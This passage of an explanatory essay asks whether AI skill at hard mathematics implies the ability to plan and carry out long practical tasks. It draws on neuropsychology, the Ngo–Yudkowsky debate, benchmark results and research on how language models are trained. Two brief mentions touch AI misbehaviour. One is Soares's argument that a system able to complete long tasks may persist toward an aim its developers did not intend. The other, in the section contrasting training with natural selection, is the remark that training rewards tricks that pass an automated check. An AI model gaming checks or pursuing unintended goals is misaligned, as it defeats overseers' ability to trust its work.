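Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) can produce a similar pattern without an injury. In 2009, Thomas Brown, Philipp Reichel and Donald Quinlan reported on 157 adults with ADHD and IQs of at least 120, a score about one person in eleven reaches. They found that 73% of the adults were significantly impaired on at least five of eight measures of executive function.

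The figure is less striking than it looks because five of the eight measures came from a questionnaire on problems in daily life, and doctors diagnose ADHD partly by such problems. The adults had also come to a clinic for help, so the sample left out people with high IQs who were coping well. In 2010, Kevin Antshel and colleagues made a fairer comparison, between adults with and without ADHD who all had IQs of at least 120. Those with ADHD did worse on tests of executive function.

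We can't tell from these studies how common the combination is, but they show that a high IQ doesn't guarantee good executive control. This fits Friedman and colleagues' finding that only one of three executive functions predicted intelligence. One objection to the injury studies is that patients may have kept abilities they acquired with a healthy brain. That objection doesn't apply here, because ADHD begins in childhood and these adults developed high test ability despite their difficulties.

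### Calculating without language

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, often a stroke in the left half of the brain. In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men with large left-brain injuries and severe problems with grammar. People with such problems may understand "dog", "chased" and "man" but not know from the sentence who chased whom. Yet the three men could do all the basic kinds of calculation, including problems with brackets. These problems require understanding how the parts of an expression fit together, much as in a sentence, since 5 − (3 − 1) is 3 while (5 − 3) − 1 is 1.

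Some people with aphasia can also compose music, solve logic puzzles and work out what others are thinking, as *Large Language Models* (2023) notes in a discussion of this research. Adults therefore don't need intact grammar to calculate or reason. Solving a logic puzzle doesn't show that these people can plan a project well, because the puzzle, like a tower puzzle, provides most of the structure.

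Most people with aphasia also have difficulty with calculation. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* found that, in people with brain damage, language was strongly related to exact number skills, such as counting, calculating and converting digits into words. This is compatible with Varley's finding, because a large stroke often damages neighbouring areas that have different functions, and many number tasks use words. A few clear exceptions are enough to show that calculation can survive without grammar, even if the two are often lost together.

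A form of aphasia that gradually worsens also probably affects number skills in ways that language problems don't explain. *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders*, a review, describes a study in which 14 people with this condition did worse than 28 healthy people at recognising numbers, converting them and above all calculating. Their overall results were still worse after the researchers allowed for language.

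### Language and thought in brain scans

Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson argued in 2024 that language is mainly a tool for communication and not for thought. Their evidence came partly from people with aphasia and partly from brain scans. Certain brain areas, mostly on the left, respond strongly when people read or hear sentences but very little when they do arithmetic or solve logic problems. Difficult problems instead activate the multiple-demand network, and damage to that network lowers fluid intelligence.

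Brain scans show which areas are active during a task but not whether the person needs them. Injuries help to answer that question by revealing which abilities remain when an area is damaged. Both kinds of evidence separate language from reasoning more clearly than they separate mathematics from planning, because the multiple-demand network probably contributes to both mathematics and planning.

*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that separate mechanisms for language and thought in adults do not show that the two develop separately. Varley's patients had used language for decades before they lost it, and language may have helped them learn arithmetic. The paper adds that language may influence many kinds of thinking that studies of aphasia do not test.

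### Formal and functional skill in language models

Mahowald, Blank and Tenenbaum (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, applied this research to AI. They distinguish formal linguistic competence (knowing the rules and patterns of a language) from functional competence (understanding and using language in the world). Functional competence draws on abilities outside language, such as logical reasoning and keeping track of a situation. In Sussman's block puzzle, "First put A on B, then put B on C" shows formal competence because it is perfect English, but it fails as a plan.

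Mahowald and colleagues concluded that language models were surprisingly good at formal competence but unreliable at functional tasks, for which they often needed special training or separate programs. Their conclusion about formal competence still holds. Their conclusion about functional tasks described the models of early 2023 and is out of date as a general verdict, especially in mathematics and formal reasoning, where models have improved greatly. Developers achieved much of this improvement by training models further on problems with checkable answers, which supports the earlier observation that functional tasks often required special training.

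They also proposed that a model that uses language as people do might need separate mechanisms for formal competence, as the brain has. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) discusses the related idea that models would be better at functional tasks if their formal and functional mechanisms were as distinct as people's. If they are not, developers might need new designs or training methods to separate them. Brain research can suggest this idea but cannot establish it, because the human arrangement may be only one of several that work.

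The distinction explains why fluent writing is poor evidence of good planning. It helps less in predicting whether a model that excels at mathematics can plan, because mathematical reasoning and planning are both functional skills. A model can improve greatly at one functional task and remain poor at another, just as EVR kept his reasoning scores but lost the ability to manage his affairs.

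## Whether solving hard mathematics is already a form of planning

If solving a hard mathematical problem is a form of planning, then a system that excels at mathematics must already be able to plan, at least in mathematics. The claim is that hard mathematics requires planning, so correlations between the two abilities in people can't settle it. It is most convincing for long proofs, where nobody can foresee every step at the start.

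### A proof as a planning problem

The definition of a planning domain fits mathematics closely. A state is the set of statements the solver has established so far. An action is a reasoning step that adds a statement, and it is possible only if the state contains the statements it relies on. The goal is any state that contains the theorem. A proof is then a plan in the same sense as a list of moves that builds a tower of blocks.

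For example, n³ − n is a multiple of 6 for every whole number n. When n is 2, 3 or 4, it equals 6, 24 or 60. A proof takes four steps:

1. Rewrite n³ − n as (n − 1) × n × (n + 1), which is three whole numbers in a row multiplied together.
2. One of any two neighbouring whole numbers is even, so the product is a multiple of 2.
3. One of any three whole numbers in a row is a multiple of 3, so the product is a multiple of 3.
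4. A number that is a multiple of both 2 and 3 is a multiple of 6.

Step 4 requires steps 2 and 3, so they are subgoals. Step 1 achieves neither, just as moving block C to the table achieves neither half of the goal in Sussman's puzzle. Other reasonable first moves don't help. Testing one value of n after another never ends. Writing an even n as 2k gives 2(4k³ − k), which is clearly even, but the solver must still show that 4k³ − k is a multiple of 3. A good solver notices that this is no easier than the original problem and goes back.

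Longer proofs need this kind of foresight much more. With 20 possible steps at each point, there are about 10³⁹ sequences of 30 steps. If the solver can guess an intermediate statement, called a lemma, that lies halfway along the proof, two searches of 15 steps are enough, with about 7 × 10¹⁹ sequences in total. Choosing a lemma is risky because a solver can spend months trying to prove one that turns out to be false or useless.

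Some mathematics involves no planning, though. A student who has memorised the four steps can write them down without looking ahead. Even an apparent breakthrough can come from memory or searching. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that the model GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The model had found existing solutions in papers that Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, did not know about (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

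### Red cars and blue cars

In September 2021, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, debated whether an AI system could become very good at mathematics without becoming good at pursuing goals in the world. Yudkowsky thinks advanced AI is likely to be disastrous. Ngo was more hopeful, partly because he expected AI systems to understand the world very well before they could act in it effectively.

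Yudkowsky pointed out that human mathematics involves many goals, since people prove smaller theorems on the way to larger ones. He also noted that people prove theorems with abilities that evolved for making hand axes and dealing with one another. If mathematics draws on such general abilities, a system that learns it deeply may acquire abilities that work elsewhere too. He compared this to a system that learns to drive red cars and can then drive blue ones without being trained to, because driving doesn't depend on a car's color.

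A system could instead learn a separate trick for each kind of problem. Yudkowsky answered that hard problems contain many subproblems, and that training will often find one set of methods that works for all of them before it finds a separate solution to each.

He did not claim this always happens. He thought a fairly shallow system might prove a theorem just beyond human reach by memorising huge numbers of proof patterns, with a separate program directing the search. Such a system could be superhuman at formal proofs without being much of an agent.

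Ngo replied that mathematics depends more on recognising patterns than running a company does. A chief executive also needs long-term memory, motivation, awareness of their own thinking and the ability to act coherently over long periods. He imagined an AI system trained on scientific experiments lasting hours or days. It might reason extremely well over that time but lose track of what it was doing after a week or a month, because nothing in its training had required a longer memory.

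Yudkowsky recalled a language model that was trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) and could then handle about 4,000. Ngo agreed that a tenfold extension was unsurprising, and Yudkowsky said he would not be surprised by a hundredfold one. If Ngo's imagined system had trained on eight-hour tasks, a tenfold extension would let it handle tasks of 80 hours, or two working weeks, and a hundredfold extension would let it handle tasks of about 20 working weeks. So part of their disagreement is about how far a system can go beyond the length of its training tasks, which researchers can measure.

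They also disagreed about which way intuition misleads people. Yudkowsky argued that people who don't know what theorem proving involves will imagine abilities are more separate than they are. Ngo saw the opposite risk, that people lump abilities together when they don't know how each works. Yudkowsky accepted that this happens too. Someone who knew nothing about eyes and ears might assume that any creature able to see could also hear.

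Ngo then asked about a system that only writes plans for people to carry out. Yudkowsky replied that it would be one line of code away from a system that acts. Even if that is true of the software, the system might not act well. Shallice and Burgess's patients formed the right intentions and still failed at their errands. A system that only plans could avoid this problem if someone described the new situation to it after every surprise and asked for a new plan. But that person would be keeping track of events and noticing errors, which is much of the work of carrying out a plan.

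### Long tasks and persistence

Nate Soares, who moderated the debate, later argued that a system able to complete long tasks will act as if it wants something. He means that it keeps reaching the same outcome from different starting points and despite obstacles, whether or not it has feelings. A chess program does this in a small way by reaching checkmate whatever its opponent plays. In a long project, surprises keep upsetting the plan, and a system that changed its aim after each one would rarely finish. Soares adds that the aim it sticks to may not be the one its developers intended.

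He describes this connection as almost a tautology. It describes what success at long tasks would involve, but doesn't show whether a system that is good at mathematics will have it. A program that searches for proofs does return to its target after every failure, but the only obstacle it meets is an argument that doesn't work. When a conference venue floods or a speaker stops replying, the organiser has to recognise that the goal is in danger before persistence can help.

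### What practical work adds

Planning a proof and planning a conference both involve subgoals and looking ahead, but they differ in other ways:

| | Proving a theorem | Organising a conference |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The problem and the rules are known from the start | Nobody knows how many people will come |
| Undoing a step | The solver can cross out a bad step and loses only time | The deposit on the wrong hall is gone |
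| Other people | Nobody responds to a half-finished proof | Speakers, suppliers and rival events change their own plans |
| Feedback | A program can check each formal step immediately | Bad publicity shows up months later in ticket sales, mixed with luck |
| Success | A formal proof is either valid or not | People may disagree about whether the event was worthwhile |

A solver that can check and retry each step can succeed with much lower accuracy than one whose mistakes are final. If a solver gets each step of a ten-step proof right only one time in five, and a program catches every mistake immediately, it will finish the proof in about fifty attempts on average. In a ten-step task where every mistake is final, the same solver would succeed about once in ten million tries (0.2¹⁰). To have an even chance, it would have to get each step right about 93% of the time. A system can therefore be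 very good at mathematics but very bad at organising, even though both require planning.

The contrast is weaker for mathematical research as a whole, because researchers also have to decide which questions are worth asking. A mathematician writing for CNA believes that current AI models lack this skill (*From solving to ‘digesting’*, 2026). Practical work varies too. For example, a programmer can often undo a change and test the new version within seconds.

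Science lies between mathematics and planning. Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed a system that analyses data from a particle collider that it neither built nor ran. It would have to form hypotheses about the real world, which a theorem prover doesn't have to do. A system that designed its own experiments would also have to work out which results would distinguish one hypothesis from another. Ngo thought a system could have a little of this ability or a lot, depending on its training data. Yudkowsky thought the degree of ability mattered less than the underlying machinery needed to have any of it.

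### Whether long-term strategy rewards intelligence

In 2022 the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued that skill at short tasks may give little advantage in long-term strategy. They count designing a bridge or writing software as short tasks, because other people can evaluate the result on its own merits. Nobody can judge a ten-year company strategy with confidence until the company has tried it.

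They argue that the world is too unpredictable for very elaborate strategies to be worthwhile. They compare this to weather forecasting, where complicated methods do much better than simple ones a few days ahead, but the advantage shrinks for longer forecasts.

Suppose a company's circumstances each month correlate 0.8 with those of the month before, and the rest is chance. Someone who knows the present perfectly can predict 0.8², or 64%, of the variation one month ahead. A year ahead, the figure falls to 0.8²⁴, or about 0.5%, so even a highly skilled forecaster would do hardly better than a novice.

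Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, objected that some important processes, such as resource accumulation and technological development, change slowly or keep growing. If a process has a correlation of 0.99 from one month to the next, 79% of its variation is still predictable after a year. A strategist can plan around the slow processes and settle the details later. Barak and Edelman answered that fairly simple models capture the predictable part best, so greater intelligence would still add little. They therefore disagree about how much of the slow change only a sophisticated planner could foresee.

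Barak and Edelman also cited scores from Swedish army entrance tests, in which men in professions such as engineering, law and medicine did better than chief executives and politicians. Kosoy replied that this may only show that such tests stop being informative at high levels. Another commenter pointed out that companies choose leaders for other qualities as well, which lowers their average intelligence even if intelligence always helps. For example, if boards chose people 3 standard deviations above average in overall suitability, and suitability correlated 0.4 with intelligence, their expected intelligence would be only 1.2 standard deviations above average.

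Barak and Edelman doubt that a company run by AI would have much advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, though they don't claim that AI systems can't learn to plan over several years. If they are right about unpredictability, detailed plans soon go out of date, and responding well to events matters more. Such responses are part of execution, and proving theorems gives little practice in them.

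### How far AI mathematics has come

AI systems have improved at mathematics very quickly. In mid-2024, they still found high-school mathematics challenging, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems with known answers. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems, or 13%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% for a later model.

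The two scores may not be strictly comparable, because the first comes from Epoch AI's own test and the second from OpenAI's announcement of its model. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 problems and their solutions. This calls for caution, but access to 58% of the problems could not by itself produce a score of nearly 100%.

AI systems solve far fewer problems that no person has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests AI systems on 68 difficult Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. The system must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every logical step. It gets one attempt at each problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours of working time.

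Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that, in the first results, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems and four other models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five, at a total cost of more than $220,000. It solved one of these in all six attempts but two others in only one attempt out of three.

Having to use Lean makes the test harder than the mathematics alone would. An earlier AI solution to a different Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on.

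Later results are better. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems (25%), according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a large release by OpenAI on 6 October. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model had solved at least 372 of about 4,000 problems (9%). Only 127 of the solutions came with computer-checkable code, and OpenAI did not publish a list of the failures. Zvi's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) notes that most of the results came from a single prompt and that OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts.

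On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. AIAIAI.FYI's *Math*, a page of news summaries, lists a report that the Lean code passed its check in under 48 hours. Somebody also has to confirm that the code states the hypothesis correctly, and soon after the announcement Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* (2026) noted that nobody outside the team had yet reported doing so.

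### How much planning the results required

The Erdős problems in Epoch AI's test were unsolved in August 2026, so Astra could not have recalled a solution. It disproved one after 15 hours of work and proved another after 16. Epoch AI gave it a to-do list, a memory for notes and the ability to delegate work to other agents. These helped with organisation, but Astra still had to choose the steps of each new proof. This is good evidence of planning within mathematics, and of some execution too, since Astra had to keep track of its work and recover from failed attempts.

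The search program that Yudkowsky thought a shallow prover would need can be very simple. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. Its most elaborate version coordinates several agents with an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps and varies the more promising attempts. According to *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026), a Russian news report, a simpler agent that just alternated between writing proofs and checking them in Lean also solved all nine, although it cost more on the hardest ones. Both did well where a complex argument could be split into subtasks, but neither could solve problems that required an extensive new theory.

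In the Riemann proof, a person did some of the planning. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem, and Claude supplied key steps. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes repeated attempts that relied heavily on his expertise, in contrast to OpenAI's single prompts. We can't tell from this whether Claude would have found the same approach without him.

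So hard mathematics requires planning, but it may not teach the kind of planning that a conference requires. The skill may transfer, as in Yudkowsky's example of the blue car, or a conference may be more like a boat, which has an engine and a steering wheel but takes other skills to handle. Digi24's *Ar putea fi „cel mai important moment din istoria matematicii”* (2026) reports that some researchers expect training on hard mathematics to build perseverance that is useful in other fields. OpenAI presents Astra as excellent at both mathematics and operating computers, and presumably trained it for both, so its results can't show whether training on mathematics improves other skills.

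## What the training of language models rewards

Developers usually train a language model in stages. The model first learns to predict text, then imitates example answers, and finally attempts tasks and receives a score for each attempt. Each stage strengthens whatever improves the score, so whether a model learns to plan and to carry out plans depends on whether doing so improves the score.

### Predicting the next token

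In the first stage, called pre-training, the model reads a passage and gives a probability to every token that could come next. The loss for the passage is

L = −Σᵢ log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where xᵢ is the token that actually appears at position i. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, it adds 0.69 to the loss. At 0.9 it adds only 0.11. Training adjusts the strengths of the model's connections to make the total as small as possible.

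The formula has no term for planning, but much of the text comes from people who planned ahead. Someone who starts a recipe with heating the oven already knows that a cake will go into it, and a model that infers this can predict the first line better. A comment on a LessWrong forum post, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, gives a smaller example. When asked what to call someone who studies the stars, Claude answers "An astronomer". To choose "An" rather than "A", it must already be predicting that the next word will start with a vowel.

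Pre-training gives less reason to learn execution. The model predicts each token from the real text before it and never from its own earlier output, a method called teacher forcing. So it gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes, although it reads about people who recover from theirs. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, discuss the common worry that errors build up when the model continues its own text. With a 1% chance of error at each token, a 200-token answer has a 13% chance of containing no errors (0.99²⁰⁰). They regard this as a failure to carry out a plan, which a separate program could perhaps repair by checking the text and going back. Their main concern is that a model may never learn to plan.

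### Preparing for later tokens

A language model does a fixed amount of computation at each token, and it can reuse the intermediate results at later tokens. Researchers can often predict upcoming words from these intermediate results. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) describes two possible reasons. In "pre-caching", the model computes something that doesn't help predict the next token but will help later. With "breadcrumbs", whatever helps predict the next token also happens to help later.

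Ordinary training can produce pre-caching. Write ℓⱼ for the loss at position j and θᵢ for the connection strengths as the model uses them at position i. Training follows the sum

Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ, over all j ≥ i

The terms with j = i improve the next prediction, while those with j > i change the computation at one token to improve later predictions, even if this makes the next one somewhat worse. Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models without the j > i terms and compared them with ordinary models.

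The first experiment used an invented task that was nearly impossible without preparation. The model reads a series of random numbers. At some positions it must repeat the current number x, but at others it must add up sin(10x) for the previous ten numbers. A small network can manage this if it computes each sine as the number arrives, but not if it leaves all ten until the sum is required. When 30% of positions required the sum, the ordinary model had an error of 0.003 and the myopic model had an error of 1.03. Always answering zero would give an error of 1.26.

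Pre-caching made little difference on ordinary English when Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, a small model with 124 million connection strengths. The loss per token was 3.28 for the ordinary version, 3.40 for the myopic one and 5.33 for a version that could see only the current token. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 3.8%, 3.3% and 0.5% for the correct token, so the myopic model kept most of the benefit of reading the earlier text. The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size in a family of models with up to 2.8 billion connection strengths. Those models are still small by current standards, and pre-caching may matter more in the largest ones.

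Later work has not settled how much models prepare for later tokens. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examined Google's Gemma 2 and found that pre-cached information contributed less to predicting tokens up to five places ahead than information the model was using anyway. The paper calls this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that models trained on text from a simple artificial grammar stored information mainly about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths also stored a good deal about later ones. Models probably prepare further ahead when doing so helps them predict their training text.

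### A rhyme chosen in advance

The best-known evidence of planning inside a language model comes from a rhyming couplet. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line that ended in "grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had guessed that it wrote such lines word by word, without much forethought.

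The researchers built an approximate copy of the network out of "features", units that each become active for a recognisable idea. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written the second line. This could have been a side effect, so the researchers changed the features in the original model and had it write the line again. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "habit" and changed earlier words to suit. They also inserted the feature for "rabbit" or "green" while the model completed a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with that word in 70% of cases. In the couplet, changing the features had an effect only when it was done at the line break.

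This fits the definition of planning on a very small scale, because the model chooses an ending for the line and then picks words that lead to it. Changing the supposed plan changed the line, which is stronger evidence than being able to predict later words from the model's intermediate results.

Lindsey and colleagues found such features in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not always plan its rhymes, or the method may have missed some plans. They say the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. The plan also covers just one line. Claude 3.5 Haiku had presumably gone through later stages of training, so the finding doesn't prove that next-token prediction produced the ability.

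### A star-shaped graph

Bachmann and Nagarajan devised a task that is easy to solve but that next-token training fails to teach. In a small version, three arms lead out from point 7:

- 7 → 2 → 9 → 4
- 7 → 5 → 1 → 8
- 7 → 3 → 6 → 0

The model receives the nine connections in random order, along with the start (7) and the goal (8), and has to write the route 7, 5, 1, 8. Only the first step is difficult to choose. It is easy to find by working backwards, because the only connection into 8 comes from 1 and the only one into 1 comes from 5.

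Teacher forcing turns the route into three separate predictions:

1. Given 7, predict 5. The model has to know which arm leads to the goal.
2. Given 7 and 5, predict 1. Only one connection leads out of 5, so the model can look it up.
3. Given 7, 5 and 1, predict 8. The model can look this up too.

A model that learns the look-up and guesses the first step gets 78% of its predictions right on average but only 33% of its routes. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

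The shortcut also makes the first step harder to learn. Once the look-up works, the later steps add nothing to the loss, so the model no longer learns anything about the route from them. It has to learn the whole backward search from whether its first step was right. A search with one faulty part does no better than guessing, so getting most of the parts right doesn't help the model find the rest. If there were ten possible operations for each of five parts, only one of 100,000 combinations would work.

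Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several models on 200,000 graphs with different labels. They used two kinds of network to check that the problem wasn't specific to one design. The models learned the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they found the right route about as often as random guessing would. When the researchers supplied a random first step, most models followed that step's arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

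Training the models to write the route backwards solved the problem, because each step then has only one possible answer. The researchers also tried hiding the earlier steps, so the models had to predict the whole route from the graph. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the models could not learn even the training examples.

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that people have used the task to argue that next-token prediction has fundamental limits, which may extend to more complex planning. The experiment shows that a model can become excellent at most next-token predictions without learning to plan, even when a simple method exists. But the model had to answer immediately. If it could first write "8 comes from 1, and 1 comes from 5", it could replace the difficult prediction with a series of look-ups.

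Published text often leaves out this kind of working. A novel, for example, rarely comes with its author's outline. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, though they did not test it, that a model trained on novels learns to resolve a conflict using the backstory it has just read, but not to invent a backstory with the conflict in mind.

### Rewards for answers and rewards for tasks

After pre-training, developers often use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model is trained to imitate example answers. The loss is the same as in pre-training, and the model still predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens. But worked solutions contain more explicit reasoning than most text, so they can teach some of the steps that a novel leaves out.

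In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, including mistakes. One widely used method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Suppose two of eight attempts are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0. The average is 0.25, so the correct attempts are 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below. Training then makes every token in the correct attempts more likely and every token in the others less likely.

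In mathematics, the score usually depends only on the final answer, so a model that notices its approach is hopeless and starts again can still receive full marks. This rewards planning within a solution and one part of execution, catching errors. But these errors are on paper, and the model loses only time by making them.

Developers can instead let the model act in an environment, such as a computer with files and programs, and score the state it leaves behind. A convincing description of what to do earns no credit unless the actions work. The model's mistakes can also affect later steps, for example if it deletes a file that it needs later. The model can raise its score by keeping track of the situation, checking whether a command worked and stopping at the right point.

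This works less well on long tasks, however. Yeo, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *HINT-SD* that a final score shows whether the task succeeded but not which actions were responsible. If one mistake ruins a task of forty actions, GRPO also makes the 39 good ones less likely. When success is rare, the model may learn nothing. Suppose it gets each action right 90% of the time and cannot recover from a mistake. It will complete forty actions in 1.5% of attempts, and 89% of groups of eight attempts will contain no success. Every attempt in such a group scores the same as the group's average, so GRPO reinforces none of them.

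Yeo and colleagues' method uses the completed attempt to identify the actions that contributed to a failure, and corrects only those. On two tests of software tool use, it beat a method that gives feedback after every turn by up to 13.6 percentage points on average. Models can therefore learn more from practice on long tasks than they would from the final score alone.

### Training on mathematics alone

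Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, took Qwen3-14B-Base, a model that had only been pretrained, and trained three copies of it on mathematics alone. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. The other two learned by imitating a larger model's correct solutions, one with long reasoning and one without. The researchers then tested all three on other subjects, including ACPBench, a set of questions about actions, their effects and plans.

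| Training | Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | Planning questions (ACPBench) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 13.0 | 10.7 | 29.7 | 69.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 55.7 | 65.4 | 40.6 | 70.0 |
| Imitation, long reasoning | 52.0 | 68.6 | 21.9 | 42.3 |
| Imitation, no long reasoning | 16.0 | 69.3 | 23.5 | 41.4 |

All three copies improved greatly on the planning questions, but better mathematics can't be the main reason, because the copy that improved most on planning barely improved on contest mathematics. A model that has only been pre-trained often fails to give its answer in the form that a test expects, and any training on questions and answers might have fixed that. A fourth copy trained on history questions, for example, would have helped to show whether the mathematics mattered.

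The low starting score on planning also affects Huan and colleagues' measure of transfer, which divides the average relative gain on other tests by the average relative gain in mathematics. For reinforcement learning, the result is about 80% on reasoning tests outside mathematics. Most of this comes from the planning test, ACPBench, where the score rose sixfold. Without ACPBench, the published scores give about 15%.

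The results on programming and instructions are easier to interpret, because the original model already did reasonably well on both. Reinforcement learning improved programming and left instruction-following intact, while imitation harmed both. An agent that stops following its instructions will carry out plans badly, so some mathematical training may make execution worse. Huan and colleagues found the same contrast among more than 20 existing models. Those trained by reinforcement learning carried their gains in mathematics over to other fields better than those trained by imitation, though most of the models that were good at mathematics failed to do so.

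One likely reason is that reinforcement learning changes a model less than imitation does. Huan and colleagues checked where the original model would have ranked each token that a trained copy wrote. The rank shifted by about one place on average after reinforcement learning and by more than ten after imitation without long reasoning.

### Mathematical models that plan badly

*From Atomic to Agentic* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested planning and the use of feedback within mathematics. In one task, a model had to write an ordered plan for solving a problem, and another language model compared that plan with a reference plan. Other tasks required the model to choose the next step in a half-finished solution, find the first error or suggest a repair.

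Two models specialised in mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-72B and DeepSeek-Math-V2, scored 11.2 and 13.6 out of 100 on writing plans. Two general models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek's V3.2, scored 85.1 and 76.1. The specialised models also did poorly at suggesting repairs, scoring 11.4 and 9.5 against 34.7 for GPT-5.2. Kuang and colleagues suggest that specialised training in mathematics may weaken these abilities.

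Specialisation can't be the whole explanation, because two general models did even worse. GLM-4.7 scored 8.3 on writing plans, although it scored 95.7 on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 7.2 on plans and 81.5 on the contest. All these models also differ in size, age and many other respects.

Some low scores may come from misunderstanding the task or the format. Qwen2.5-Math scored 85.9 on MATH, a standard mathematics test, but only 6.0 on this benchmark's calculation problems, and it is unlikely to be that bad at calculating. DeepSeek-Math-V2 scored 83.1 on the same problems, so misunderstanding is a less likely explanation for its low planning score. That planning score is better evidence that a model can learn to reach correct answers without learning to set out a plan in advance. A model can earn a reward for the final answer without such a plan by working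 out each step as it goes.

### Practice with short and long plans

Developers rarely know which examples of planning were in a model's pre-training data, so it is hard to tell where its planning ability came from. Men, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, avoided this problem by controlling the planning examples from pre-training onwards. They invented worlds of alchemy, livestock farming and electronic assembly, in which an agent makes new items by combining others. A potion might need either a dragon scale or both silver water and powdered horn, and each ingredient may have its own recipes. Because the rules are made up, the models cannot answer from general knowledge.

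Models pre-trained only on single steps did not learn to combine them into long plans, just as the child in the earlier example who practises only addition still can't do long multiplication. Adding a small number of long examples helped substantially. Models that wrote out how each action would change the situation did better on long tasks than models that only named the next action. Examples with poor decisions severely reduced performance, because the errors accumulated over a long task.

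Reinforcement learning helped only within a certain range. Some tasks were so easy after pre-training that it was unnecessary, and others were so far beyond the model that it didn't work. The range was wider for on-policy distillation, in which the model acts and a teacher model evaluates every token it writes. The loss is

Σₖ Σₜ D(pₖₜ ‖ qₖₜ)

where pₖₜ is the model's set of probabilities for token t in turn k, qₖₜ is the teacher's, and D measures how far apart they are. If a task takes forty turns of 50 tokens each, the model gets 2,000 corrections, where a final reward would give it one score. This advantage depends on having an excellent teacher. Distillation was also risky when the teacher used procedures that the model had never met, because it could damage the model's existing knowledge without fully establishing the new procedures.

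Men and colleagues then trained models with several teachers from different worlds. Planning ability carried over to a new world when the worlds required compatible patterns of planning. When the patterns conflicted completely, learning one world made the model forget another. By the same logic, mathematics should help with practical planning where both use the same patterns, such as working backwards from a goal. But the study did not train on mathematics, and its worlds have fixed rules, which organizing a conference does not.

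### How training differs from natural selection

A language model can do well at next-token prediction and at reinforcement learning on mathematics without ever acting on its conclusions, whereas natural selection could favor human reasoning only through what people did with it.

Training on agentic tasks narrows the difference, because it rewards reasoning only when that reasoning leads to actions that work, but some difference remains. The developer can reset the environment after every attempt, so even a disastrous mistake has no lasting effect. A program often checks whether the task succeeded, and training rewards anything that passes the check, including tricks that no customer would accept, whereas the Yanomamö hunters could eat an armadillo only if they had actually caught it.

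Developers also choose which tasks a model practises, and programming tasks give it no practice in dealing with suppliers who stop replying. A company might train one model almost entirely on mathematics and another on both mathematics and long tasks. The two could get the same score in a mathematics contest but differ greatly in what they can carry out.

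## How well language models make plans

The most direct way to test a model's planning is to describe a problem, ask for a complete plan and check whether the plan would work. Nothing in the described world changes while the model works, so it doesn't have to cope with surprises. Older models almost always failed these tests. The best recent ones do about as well as specialised planning programs, although researchers have found very simple puzzles that some capable models fail to solve.

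### Checking a plan in Blocksworld

Blocksworld is a family of block-stacking problems that includes Sussman's puzzle. In the usual version, a robot hand holds one block at a time and has four actions:

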